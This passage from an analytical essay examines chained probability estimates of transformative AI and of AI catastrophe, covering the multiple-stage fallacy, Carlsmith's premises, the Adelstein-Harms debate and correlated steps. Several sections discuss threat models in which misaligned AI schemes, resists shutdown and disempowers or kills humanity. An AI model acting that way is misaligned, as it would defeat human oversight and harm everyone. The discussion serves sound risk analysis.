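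Learning speed is one example. A human takes about 20 years to become a competent researcher, and Christiano argued that an AI running at ten times human speed could do the same in two. Developers can also run tens of thousands of copies at once and combine what they learn. If a physical skill took 10,000 consecutive one-hour rounds of practice, training would take a little over a year. Other commenters added that an AI needs to learn a job only once, since its developers can then copy it, while every new doctor has to go through medical school. Sanders accepted nearly all of Christiano's points about parallel training but thought that slow or costly feedback from the real world would remain a bottleneck. He noted that companies seldom hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever and well-read, and suspected that this was at least partly rational.

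Commenters also questioned the need for robots, since an AI could hire humans to do physical work. Sanders agreed that an AI could have great influence this way, but thought it would be silly to say that AI had automated all human work if everyone still had to go to work. He was right about the contest's definition, but anyone who uses a different one can remove the step, which raises the overall estimate to 0.67%.

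### What driving implies about the brain estimate

Christiano was most skeptical of the cost step. If a brain really does 10²⁰ useful calculations per second, he argued, existing AI should be much worse than it is. He tested the estimate on driving, using the paper's probabilities. These were a 60% chance of developing the necessary algorithms and, as he read the paper, about a 20% chance that software would need 1,000 times less computing than the brain. Multiplied together, they gave a 12% chance of matching a brain by 2043 with 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, it should need 10¹⁶. Self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴, by his estimate, so he argued that the paper's authors should have been shocked that the cars could drive at all.

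Sanders called this an excellent argument and said perhaps he should update, though he felt resistant. He pointed out that the cars learned far more slowly than teenagers and struggled in crowded parking lots, in heavy snow, or when a firefighter waved them around a burning car. He suggested that robust driving might take 10% of a brain and brittle driving only 0.1%. He also acknowledged that the paper should have spent some pages on how quickly AI's computing needs would fall.

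He was willing to reduce the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the cost step and raise the paper's total to between 0.65% and 0.90%. Another commenter tried different inputs in the paper's online calculator and found that the answer depended heavily on the chance that AGI would need less than a thousandth of the brain's computing. That commenter thought uncertainty about the brain estimate should at least double the step's probability.

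### Whether the derailment steps assume the earlier successes

The probability for step 8 should be conditional on steps 1 to 7 going well. Several commenters argued that the estimate didn't fully account for this. If companies had massively expanded chip production, for example, they would probably have built factories outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. Sanders conceded that the estimate for war might be too pessimistic for this reason. Other chipmakers could take over some production, but he expected this to take years, because engineers would have to redesign the chips and factories would already have other customers.

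Regulation raises a similar problem. Heavy regulation would slow down algorithms and hardware, so if those have advanced rapidly, heavy regulation is less likely to have happened. The estimate also uses an annual depression risk of about 0.5%, close to the historical rate, but an economy in which AI was already doing much of the work might be less likely to collapse. One commenter noted that past financial crises had little visible effect on measures of AI progress, and guessed that only one in ten would derail transformative AI, instead of the one in two that the estimate assumes. This would raise the probability that no depression derails transformative AI from 95% to 99%, which barely changes the total.

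The paper gives the first five steps together only a 1.1% chance of happening by 2043, so if they do happen, they will probably finish just before the deadline. A commenter objected that this would leave almost no time for a war or pandemic to intervene. Sanders explained that 1.1% is the chance of developing transformative AI by 2043 if nothing derails it, and that the last five steps together give a 38% chance that a world otherwise on track avoids derailment. The overall estimate is therefore 1.1% × 38%.

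This makes the arithmetic coherent, but the chain includes five events that could derail progress toward transformative AI and none that could speed it up. The same commenter proposed three that could: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligence, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of producing transformative AI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the deadline. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to more than 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is still 3.3%.

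The commenter anticipated the reply that most worlds that miss the deadline might miss it by decades, too much for a boom to make up. Some of the rescue events also overlap with the first five steps, which already allow for AI that attracts investment and speeds up research. But even a small chance of rescue matters because it applies to nearly 99% of futures, while the original chain goes on multiplying only within the other 1.1%. Sanders conceded that the paper hadn't allocated any probability to these scenarios, that doing so gives much higher numbers, and that this was very reasonable.

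### AI that speeds up its own development

Christiano considered the automation of research and development one of the most important questions in forecasting AGI. An AI that could do research but not manual work would fail the contest's definition, but it could still design better algorithms, chips and robots. This would quickly make several of the later steps more likely.

Sanders agreed that AI would speed things up and said the paper's conditional probabilities accounted for this, but he expected a smaller effect. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time. If AI automated half their work, he reasoned, they could do the work of 800 people, which would be great but not revolutionary. Even AI workers as good and as cheap as humans might not change much at first, he argued, because AI companies could already have hired millions of clever people but didn't, so the constraint was willingness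 to spend.

A commenter responded that AI workers would be worth three or four times as much as humans because they could work around the clock, and that companies could copy them or move them between fields instantly. Sanders answered with a simple economic model in which research depends equally on labor and capital, including the computers used for experiments. In the standard version of this model, output is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and capital, so quadrupling labor without adding capital would only double output.

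If Christiano is right, the paper's probabilities for cost, robots, chips and power are all too low for the same reason, and correcting only one would miss most of the effect. Sanders suggested that he and Christiano disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself, and said that faster self-improvement would make the paper's probabilities look too low and too independent. Christiano thought this seemed right.

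The estimate also depends on the deadline. The authors gave transformative AI a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053. He imagined progress as an S-shaped curve, with 2043 just before the steep part. On this view, a modest speed-up could move the steep part before the deadline and greatly raise the estimate.

Sanders had finished near the top of several forecasting competitions, which made some critics hesitate. Christiano said that if this sort of method had worked on similar questions, that success would outweigh his own theoretical objections. Sanders himself advised against putting much weight on his record. His technology forecasts covered topics such as solar cell efficiency and drone deliveries, mostly over months or years. Success on those questions shows good judgment about individual events, but doesn't test a chain of ten forecasts over two decades.

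### A contest entry that ended at 14%

Another entry in the same contest started from a probability of 24.8% and adjusted it to 13.9%, about 35 times the estimate of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Its author began with four earlier forecasts and converted them to 2043 by assuming that the probability rises in a straight line. For example, a 50% chance by 2040, counted from 2022, became 58.3% by 2043. The author then took a weighted average:

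0.4 × 21.9% + 0.2 × 58.3% + 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.2 × 8.2% = 24.8%

The 21.9% came from Carlsmith's first two premises, although his APS systems could be far less capable than the contest required. The figure is also slightly miscalculated. The premises, 65% and 80%, multiply to 52%, and scaling that to 2043 gives 22.8%, which would raise the average to 25.1%.

The author next listed scenarios that might help or hinder AI, and gave each a probability and a weight for its importance. New kinds of AI algorithm had a 75% chance and a high weight. Among the hindrances, the author gave an 88% chance that companies would keep sending work to countries with cheap labor, which would reduce the incentive to automate. These scenarios produced a middle estimate of 10.2%. The final figure was a weighted average of that estimate, which counted for three-quarters, and the 24.8% starting point, which counted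 for one-quarter.

The difference between adding and multiplying is clearest for manual work. The entry gave AI a 58% chance of mastering the physical side of cooking by 2043, 15% for car repair, and 10% each for haircuts and construction. Multiplying these gives less than 0.1%, which is too low, because a robot that can repair cars is much more likely to be able to build houses too. But the entry uses a weighted sum, in which failure at haircuts only slightly reduces the estimate. AI that can't cut hair, repair cars or build houses would hardly be doing nearly all valuable work.

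The second entry also had a looser definition of success than the first. It accepted any of several outcomes, including lasting economic growth of 6% a year or a huge shift in what jobs people do, while the first paper required all of its conditions to be met. But the second entry's weights are hard to interpret. A weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that something happens in 60% of the relevant futures, as a 60% in a chain does, so nobody could show that it was wrong. The second entry avoids the risk of compounding ten pessimistic guesses, but its total doesn't follow from its parts by any rule of probability.

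### The ten steps in December 2026

The 60% for algorithms now looks too low. AI agents carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, and AI has proved major new results in mathematics. The step isn't complete, because it requires AI that can learn nearly every human task, and current systems can't. But the case for doubt in 2023 relied heavily on the field's slow progress, and progress since then has been fast.

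The evidence on learning speed is more mixed. Programming and mathematics resemble Go in the way that mattered most to Sanders, because a computer can easily check much of the work. He would have expected fast training to succeed there, and that success is weaker evidence about jobs where feedback is slow or mistakes hurt people. He offered driving as a test. His view would not change if driverless taxis were widespread across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere, whereas cars that could quickly learn the roads and rules of new countries would be strong evidence for AGI. By late 2026 driverless taxis operated in some American cities but were far from universal, so the test remains undecided.

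The 16% for cost looks much too low, at least for work done on a computer. A hypothetical language model that does a trillion calculations for each word or part of a word, and produces 100 of these per second, would do 10¹⁴ calculations per second. That is a millionth of the low end of the paper's brain estimate. A model that needed 100 times as much would only just reach the bottom of the paper's range for early AGI. Developers don't publish the sizes of their leading models, and a hard problem can take many copies working for hours. Still, Christiano's objection is stronger now that the tasks include research as well as driving.

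The robotics step remains uncertain. Better software can partly make up for a clumsy body, but it doesn't make motors last longer or sensors cheaper, and the argument from remotely operated robots still applies. Chips and power are also uncertain because factories and power stations take years to build. However, the 46% estimate assumed that AI would need an enormous amount of computing. If each AI worker needs far less, the world needs fewer chips, so good news about cost should raise this probability as well.

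AI now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it and contributes to their research. The feedback Christiano emphasized has therefore begun, but in software, where Sanders also expected large gains. They disagreed about whether those gains would spread quickly to factories and robots, which is harder to judge from what AI has done so far.

Regulation and war could still delay transformative AI past 2043. About four-fifths of the original period remains, so if the risk of derailment were spread evenly over that period, the chance of avoiding derailment would have risen only from 38% to about 45%. A change in when transformative AI is expected would matter more. Sanders explained that the derailment risks were high because transformative AI, if it came at all, would probably come so close to the deadline that a delay of a few years would make it miss. If it is now likely to come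 earlier, the same war or depression is less likely to push it past 2043.

Setting algorithms, learning and cost to 100% and leaving the other seven steps unchanged raises the total to 10.4%, 26 times the original. Also raising the robots step and the chips-and-power step to 80% each brings it to 24%. If the earlier arrival also justifies 95% for each of the five derailment steps, the total is 50%. These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the 100% for learning in the first is generous.

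## The multiple-stage fallacy and the replies to it

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who edited the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped create. Six stages at 50% multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

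By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver had given him a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put his chance at about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky used this forecast in a Facebook post that March to introduce what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", after the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Yudkowsky thought that people who had learned to avoid this error could make almost anything look improbable by cutting it into stages. He objected mainly to the 25%, and not much to Silver's starting with a low number, since Trump's success surprised many people.

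### Three ways to get a total that is too low

Yudkowsky's first complaint was that forecasters don't fully suppose that the earlier stages have happened. Imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than living through it. Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky suspected that he had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, not a Trump who had already won several states.

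An extreme example is a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. If someone draws 100 beans, the chance that all of them are blue is one in three, because the first bean determines the color of the rest. A forecaster who gives every bean a one-in-three chance of being blue and multiplies those chances will conclude that drawing 100 blue beans is practically impossible.

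If this complaint is right, forecasters who write down conditional probabilities in advance will tend to raise them once the earlier steps happen. Anyone can test this by recording the advance probabilities and asking again later, but a single case isn't enough. Trump could have barely passed the first four stages or won them easily, and Silver's number for the last two should have been an average over both possibilities. If the two were equally likely, and a narrow pass left Trump with a 25% chance while an easy one left him with 75%, the right advance figure was 50%. A market price of 75% would then be partly due to Silver's number being too low and partly due to Trump having done well. Over many forecasts, this luck should cancel out.

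Yudkowsky next complained that people forget other routes to the same outcome, so not every listed stage needs to happen. If he is right, outcomes will sometimes occur even though a listed stage failed or never took place. A forecaster can check for this error by estimating, for each stage, how likely the outcome would still be if that stage failed. If the probability is well above zero for any stage, the chain leaves out at least one route.

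Yudkowsky didn't think that treating an avoidable stage as required had played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but Arbital gives an example from it. Trump collected so many delegates that the convention fight Silver had called "Endgame" never took place. Suppose a candidate has a 40% chance of winning a majority of delegates and, if they fall short, a 30% chance of winning a contested convention. Their chance of the nomination is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%. Multiplying the two as if both were required gives 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%.

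Yudkowsky's last complaint was that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. If an event with a 90% chance is split into 24 stages, the stages must average 99.6% for the product to be 90%. A forecaster who gives each stage 95%, which sounds confident, gets 29%. Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about the dangers of overconfidence were especially vulnerable to this error. The market's price for Trump required about 90% for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other, and he thought those numbers would have sounded reckless without a market to support them.

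If this complaint is right, the total will fall as the number of stages rises, even if the event is the same. Researchers can test that by giving different people the same question divided into different numbers of stages. A forecaster working alone can merge two neighboring stages, estimate the pair directly, and see whether the answer matches the product of the two separate estimates. The pull towards the middle can also raise the total, as when someone gives 30% to a step with a true probability of 10%.

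Yudkowsky added that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages. For example, a skeptic could split "Delegate accumulation" into March, April, May and June. The four new probabilities should multiply to the old one, so a total that falls whenever someone adds detail is a warning sign. A skeptic who gives each month 80% has lowered a 50% stage to 41% without learning anything new about Trump.

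### How much Silver's forecast proves

Silver agreed that his estimate had been too low. In May 2016 he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate", in a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. If the six stages were equally likely, each would need a probability of between 68% and 73% to produce that range, which is not extreme.

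Replacing Silver's combined 25% for the last two stages with the market's 75%, and leaving the first four at 50% each, gives 4.7%, which is three times his original product but less than half of what he later considered the bottom of the reasonable range. By that later standard, he had also been too pessimistic about the early stages, where there was less evidence to update on.

Comparing Trump with his rivals would have exposed the problem in 2015. If each of the 17 main candidates for the nomination had a 50% chance at each of the six stages, their chances of winning would add up to only 17/64, or 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. The average candidate had about a 6% chance of winning, which works out to 62% per stage, so Silver needed a good reason to rank Trump well below average. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016), who also forecast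 elections, argued that the data had clearly favored Trump for a long time. Silver admitted that he hadn't built a real statistical model, and Wang agreed.

Silver's inputs were poor, but it's harder to show that dividing the forecast into stages made them poor, since many commentators dismissed Trump that summer without listing any stages.

One forecast is also weak evidence against a method, especially when a critic chose it because it failed. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, about one in fifty events given a 2% chance will happen. Few people write about the events that received a low chain estimate and then didn't happen. A fair test would compare a set of chain estimates, made before anyone knew the outcomes, with direct estimates of the same events.

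### Kaufman and the frozen brain

Yudkowsky's post gave only one other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer and blogger, had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed things that could go wrong, such as the collapse of society or the failure of the company storing him, and given each a probability. He answered Yudkowsky's complaints one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016).

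He pointed out that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote that Yudkowsky might have missed. For example, he had estimated the chance that the company would fail given that society survived. He had also tried to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had succeeded. He thought that people who could scan a frozen brain and simulate it on a computer would probably have very cheap computers, so the cost of running the simulation was unlikely to be an obstacle. But he accepted that nobody can fully adjust their beliefs to a surprise that hasn't happened, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

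A response published alongside Yudkowsky's post used Kaufman's cryonics estimate to show how much each conditional probability has to take into account. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen and stored successfully. If he were, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a big and successful industry. In that case someone would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival, and most of the other later obstacles would be smaller too. Kaufman would have needed to look for explanations like this at each of his roughly 30 probabilities.

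He had deliberately left out other routes. Doctors might revive his body directly instead of simulating his brain, but the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic, and he put the chance of this working at under 0.1%. Leaving out a route barely changes the estimate if the route's probability is small compared with the total, so the complaint matters only if a critic can name a more probable route.

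Kaufman conceded more about moderate probabilities, acknowledging that his first version had so many "other" categories that they gave a combined 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons. He had fixed this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still regarded that version as a trick for manipulating people's answers. Kaufman denied being a motivated skeptic. Two friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics was worthwhile, and before calculating he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up.

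Kaufman also defended the method in general by comparing it to a conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. If 20% of visitors look at a product, 10% of those add it to their basket and half of those pay, then 1% of visitors buy it. Kaufman wrote that funnel estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly. He gave no data, but the claim is plausible.

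The funnel example doesn't help an AI forecaster much, though. A shop can count the customers who reached each step, so the 50% who pay is a share of people who actually filled a basket. Nobody has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and a shop can record a counted 98% as easily as a counted 60%. Funnels show that the multiplication works when the inputs are good, but Yudkowsky doubted that people could supply good inputs by guessing. Kaufman asked readers for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, which would have been better evidence than either man had.

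### A true equation and doubtful inputs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken idea that the chain rule of probability is false. The rule is always true, so a bad estimate must come from bad inputs. Either the forecaster treated an optional stage as required, or they set the later probabilities without accounting for what they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. Byrnes complained that too many people remember the fallacy's name and skip over these mistakes.

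On this view, a critic has to identify the faulty stage and can't dismiss an estimate just because it has several stages. Yudkowsky's own position was stronger. He wrote that he had never reasoned this way and didn't recommend it, and Arbital quotes him as calling it "a doomed methodology". The chain rule is true, but that doesn't refute him, because people can still apply a valid method badly. Most people who multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, for example, will get the wrong answer. Experiments would be needed to show whether people can choose conditional probabilities well enough, and Yudkowsky had offered only two examples.

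Byrnes also gave a case in which earlier successes should make a forecaster less hopeful. Suppose an AI company has fixed three problems, each after noticing it, but must prevent a fourth before it occurs. Its record suggests that it reacts to problems without anticipating them, so the forecaster should lower the chance that it will prevent the fourth. If the company had prevented the first three before they arose, the forecaster should raise that chance. A forecaster updating on earlier stages should therefore consider how they happened, which can raise or lower the later probabilities.

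Pessimists can fall into the fallacy too. Someone might argue that two dozen things will change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that developers must get all of them right the first time. Multiplying two dozen 95% chances gives the same 29% chance of success as before. A skeptic could once have argued in the same way that no program would ever make pleasing pictures, since it would have to master hands, birds, composition and color. Image generators learned all of these because the problems were related. But a commenter on the comparison pointed out that their developers also went through many bad versions, and that a bad picture does no serious harm.

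### Carlsmith's answer and the 80% premise

Carlsmith cited Yudkowsky's post in his 2021 report and accepted that his six premises were open to all three complaints. He replied that using fewer premises is also risky, because readers can overlook how many conditions a short argument requires. For example, the last step of his three-premise version is that misaligned systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. A reader might give this a 60% probability without noticing that it requires the systems to do serious damage, people to fail to contain it, and the loss to be permanent.

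He also argued that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Anyone who abandons the chain still has to estimate the probability another way, and a single guess is open to the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith felt that his whole scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Someone who finds the scenario vivid and estimates its probability in one step may never have that doubt.

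His reply removes the presumption that fewer premises are safer, though it doesn't show that six is the right number. If someone's chain gives 5% and their direct guess is 20%, the gap could come from moderate probabilities in the chain or from requirements that the direct guess leaves hidden. They have to look at the steps to find out which.

An online argument over Carlsmith's second premise shows how easily critics can misjudge a step. One critic cited his 80% estimate as an example of the fallacy, reading it as the chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. 80% would be strangely low for that, but another participant pointed out that the premise is about *strong incentives* to build APS systems, which must be agents and also understand what gaining power would do for them. The critic accepted the correction.

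The participant who had corrected the critic still thought Carlsmith's estimate suffered from the fallacy, but because it missed routes to catastrophe in which AI takes over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. This participant would have put the probability of such incentives at about 90%, or perhaps 95%. Another thought even 90% was far too low, offered to bet on it, and suggested that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive. The first replied that the incentives had to be much larger than that and had to exist when APS systems became feasible, by which time some other kind of AI might be more competitive.

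They were arguing about different claims. The participant who made the correction also searched Carlsmith's report briefly and was surprised to find little about what "strong" meant. Until people agree on that, nobody can tell whether 80% reflects a reluctance to give high probabilities or a sensible estimate of a demanding claim. Raising the premise from 80% to 95% makes little difference to Carlsmith's total, which rises only from 5.1% to 6.1% if the other premises stay the same.

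### The dispute over Adelstein's 2.6%

Adelstein knew about the fallacy when he calculated his 2.6%, and he defended the estimate by saying that his probabilities were conditional. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump passed the first three stages, he seemed very likely to pass the others. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that Adelstein had made all three errors anyway.

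Harms was most convincing about the failure to update. In his third step, Adelstein expected more sophisticated methods to work where ordinary training had failed, partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behavior and discourages the rest. But reinforcement learning is a central part of ordinary training, and the third step is conditional on that training having failed. Harms called this double counting in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, because the same argument lowers the total in two steps.

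Harms had also made a mistake, by reading one of Adelstein's terms too narrowly. Adelstein had described ordinary training as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. A commenter suggested that Adelstein was using the term loosely for all the usual alignment methods, and Adelstein confirmed this when Harms asked him. The correction makes the double counting worse, because the more methods the second step includes, the fewer are left to succeed in the third.

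Some of Adelstein's reasons still hold. Researchers might learn to read an AI's internal workings, build a lie detector for it or get help from other AIs. Harms objected that catching an AI scheming doesn't make it stop. If catching it persuades people to shut it down, Adelstein has already counted that benefit in his fourth step. Harms suggested merging the two alignment steps, which together imply a 91% chance that some method works (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If Adelstein would hesitate to give 91% when asked directly, at least one of his two numbers needs to change.

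The last step has a smaller problem of the same kind. Adelstein gave a superintelligence a 20% chance of being unable to kill or disempower everyone, partly because it might need experiments that it couldn't run in secret. But this step assumes that humans have already failed to shut it down, so Harms asked why it would need secrecy. Adelstein's other reason was that there may be no cheap technology capable of killing everyone. The earlier steps don't undermine that reason and could even support it, because one possible reason there was no decisive near-disaster is that the AI is weaker than people feared.

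The complaint about missing routes mostly fails, because the 2.6% covers only misaligned AI and Adelstein's separate 8% allows for other dangers. The routes Harms listed were the misuse of AI, a gradual loss of control as people hand over power to keep up with their competitors, and dangers nobody has thought of. Harms's best example was a single rogue AI that threatens humanity with a weapon even though nearly all the others are aligned. That is a form of misalignment, so it belongs in the 2.6%. Adelstein had agreed to a paraphrase of his second step in which the "large majority" of powerful AIs turn out to be aligned and therefore pose no existential threat. That conclusion doesn't follow if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe.

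Harms based the charge of moderate probabilities on a remark in Adelstein's review that taking "the outside view" on each step leaves considerable uncertainty. An outside view judges a case by how similar cases turned out instead of by its details. Harms imagined someone using this approach to estimate humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence for a century. The person knows nothing in particular about 2093, so a 99% chance of surviving that year seems reasonable, and so does 99% for every other year. The chance of surviving all 100 years is then 37%, which makes doom 63% likely.

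The example is a good warning against using a default number for every stage, which can produce alarming totals as well as reassuring ones. It applies less to Adelstein, who had five steps and gave specific reasons for each. His numbers also don't fit the charge. Three of his five steps towards catastrophe have probabilities below 50%, and a pull towards the middle would have made those too high. Only his 90% and 80% could be too low for this reason, and raising both to 100% gives a total of 3.6%.

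Harms then used a chain himself. Adelstein had given a 60% chance that people would shut AI down after a near-disaster. Harms replied that the AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Adelstein's own calculation that five steps at 80% come to about one in three. This is the hidden conjunction that Carlsmith warned about, and 60% looks high once the requirements are written out. But Harms's list has the fault he criticized in Adelstein's. Governments that had united to defeat a frightening AI would be much more likely than usual to keep it banned, so one in three is probably too low.

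The table shows how Adelstein's total changes if he accepts the corrections. The 60% in its second row is an invented figure for a world in which ordinary training has failed, and the 67% comes from Harms's estimate of a one-in-three chance of a shutdown.

| Change to Adelstein's chain | New total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Sophisticated alignment methods fail 60% of the time, not 30% | 5.2% |
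| People fail to shut the AI down 67% of the time, not 40% | 4.3% |
| The AI is certain to be able to kill or disempower everyone | 3.2% |
| All three changes | 10.9% |

Together the changes multiply the risk by about four, even though the last two are generous to Harms. Most of the increase comes from imagining the earlier failures more fully, and none comes from a reluctance to give extreme probabilities.

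Part of the remaining disagreement is about what the chain should measure. Harms was defending a conditional claim, that everyone dies *if* anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and he thought anyone who put this below 5% was overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's original numbers give 2.9% if people build it. But Harms prefers to count a ban prompted by a warning as a way of not building it. Removing Adelstein's shutdown step as well, while keeping his other probabilities, gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, which is above Harms's threshold.

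The remaining disagreement is about AI itself. Adelstein was hopeful about ordinary training because current models mostly seem friendly, but Harms thought they seem friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. If ordinary training is certain to fail, the corrected total rises from 10.9% to 36%, a larger increase than from all the other changes combined.

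## Correlated steps and uncertain inputs

The unknown difficulty of alignment affects both alignment steps in Adelstein's chain and three of Carlsmith's premises. If alignment is very hard, aligned systems will be much harder to build (premise 3), deployed systems will be more likely to do serious damage (premise 4), and humans will have more trouble repairing or replacing them afterwards (premise 5).

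Other hidden facts can link steps. If AI becomes dangerous suddenly, developers get less practice on weaker systems and governments get less time to respond. If competition is fierce, companies have stronger incentives both to build powerful agents and to release them before they are safe. These facts act like the shared cause of several failures in a reactor.

### A chain in two possible worlds

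Suppose a chain has four steps, and we are equally likely to live in a world where alignment is hard or one where it is easy. Each step has a 90% chance of happening in the hard world and a 30% chance in the easy one, and the steps are independent within each world. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is will give each step, considered alone, a 60% chance. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.6⁴, or 13%.

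The true probability is the average of the two worlds' totals:

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 0.328 + 0.004 = 0.332

That is 33%, about two and a half times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the hard world.

The chain rule gives the same 33% if the forecaster updates the probability of each world after each step. The first step is three times as likely in the hard world as in the easy one, so once it has happened, the probability of the hard world rises from 50% to 75%. The second step then has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%.

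| Step | Chance of the hard world, given the steps above | Chance of this step, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |

The probability of the last step has to rise from 60% to 88%, although nothing about the step itself has changed. A forecaster who raises each probability only half as far as necessary gets 22% for the whole chain. The error also grows with the number of steps. With ten such steps, multiplying the 60% figures together gives 0.6%, while the true probability is 17%.

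The two worlds can also stand for two theories. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a pessimist's view of AI and an optimist's. If the first three steps happen, as the pessimist thought likely, the forecaster should trust the pessimist much more about the fourth, even without knowing which part of the pessimist's reasoning was right.

### Limits on the error

Multiplying unconditional probabilities can give a badly wrong answer, but the true probability that all the steps happen must lie within certain limits. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely step. The minimum comes from adding the steps' chances of failing. If each of four steps has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 40%, so the chance that all four happen is at least 60%. For *n* steps, the minimum is the sum of their probabilities minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative.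 Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

| Each of four steps, considered alone | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 13% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 95% |

The total is highest if a single hidden fact determines all four steps, and lowest if the failures overlap as little as possible. Dependence matters most for chains with middling probabilities, since four steps at 60% can give any total from 0% to 60%.

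The maximum can help people spot inconsistent estimates. For example, someone who thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will ever permanently disempower humanity can't consistently assign a 5% probability to a chain of events that includes disempowerment.

### When one failure helps prevent the next

Dependence can also make the true probability lower than the product. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI system causes a serious accident while it is still weak enough to contain. If that happens, governments impose strict rules, and the chance that someone later releases a far more powerful system without proper safeguards is 20%. If there is no accident, that chance is 60%. The overall chance of an unsafe release is therefore 40%, and multiplying it by the 50% chance of an accident gives 20%. The true chance of both is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

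The same event can both raise and lower the probability of later steps, because an accident is evidence that alignment is hard but also gives people a reason to act. In the two-world example, the fourth step has an 88% chance after the first three. If the third step also causes enough alarm to halve the chance of the fourth in both worlds, that 88% falls to 44%, and the total drops from 33% to 17%. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how much the earlier steps reveal and how strongly people will respond to them.

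### The Drake equation and the empty galaxy

In the two-world example, the forecaster is unsure of the inputs, since the real chance of each step could be 30% or 90%. Researchers who study the chances of alien life have a more extreme version of this problem. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, and how long civilizations remain detectable. Many published estimates are large, so it is puzzling that we have found no other civilizations, a problem known as the Fermi paradox.

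Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. They illustrated this with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilization arising around a given star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

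Suppose instead that each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Each factor still averages 0.1, and the expected number of civilizations is still 100. But the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make civilizations extremely rare. The expected number stays at 100 because other combinations produce very crowded galaxies.

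Sandberg and colleagues then collected dozens of published estimates and made new ones by picking each factor at random from the values researchers had proposed. The new estimates averaged 53 million civilizations, with a median of 100, but 30% were below one. Someone who took the whole field's views seriously should therefore not have been greatly surprised by an empty galaxy.

### How Bates got 1.6%

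Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, applied the same method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but set no deadline and assumed that people had already built AGI. The questions also excluded catastrophes that people cause by deliberately giving an AI a destructive task.

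| Step, given the ones above | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI much harder to build than tempting misaligned AGI | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
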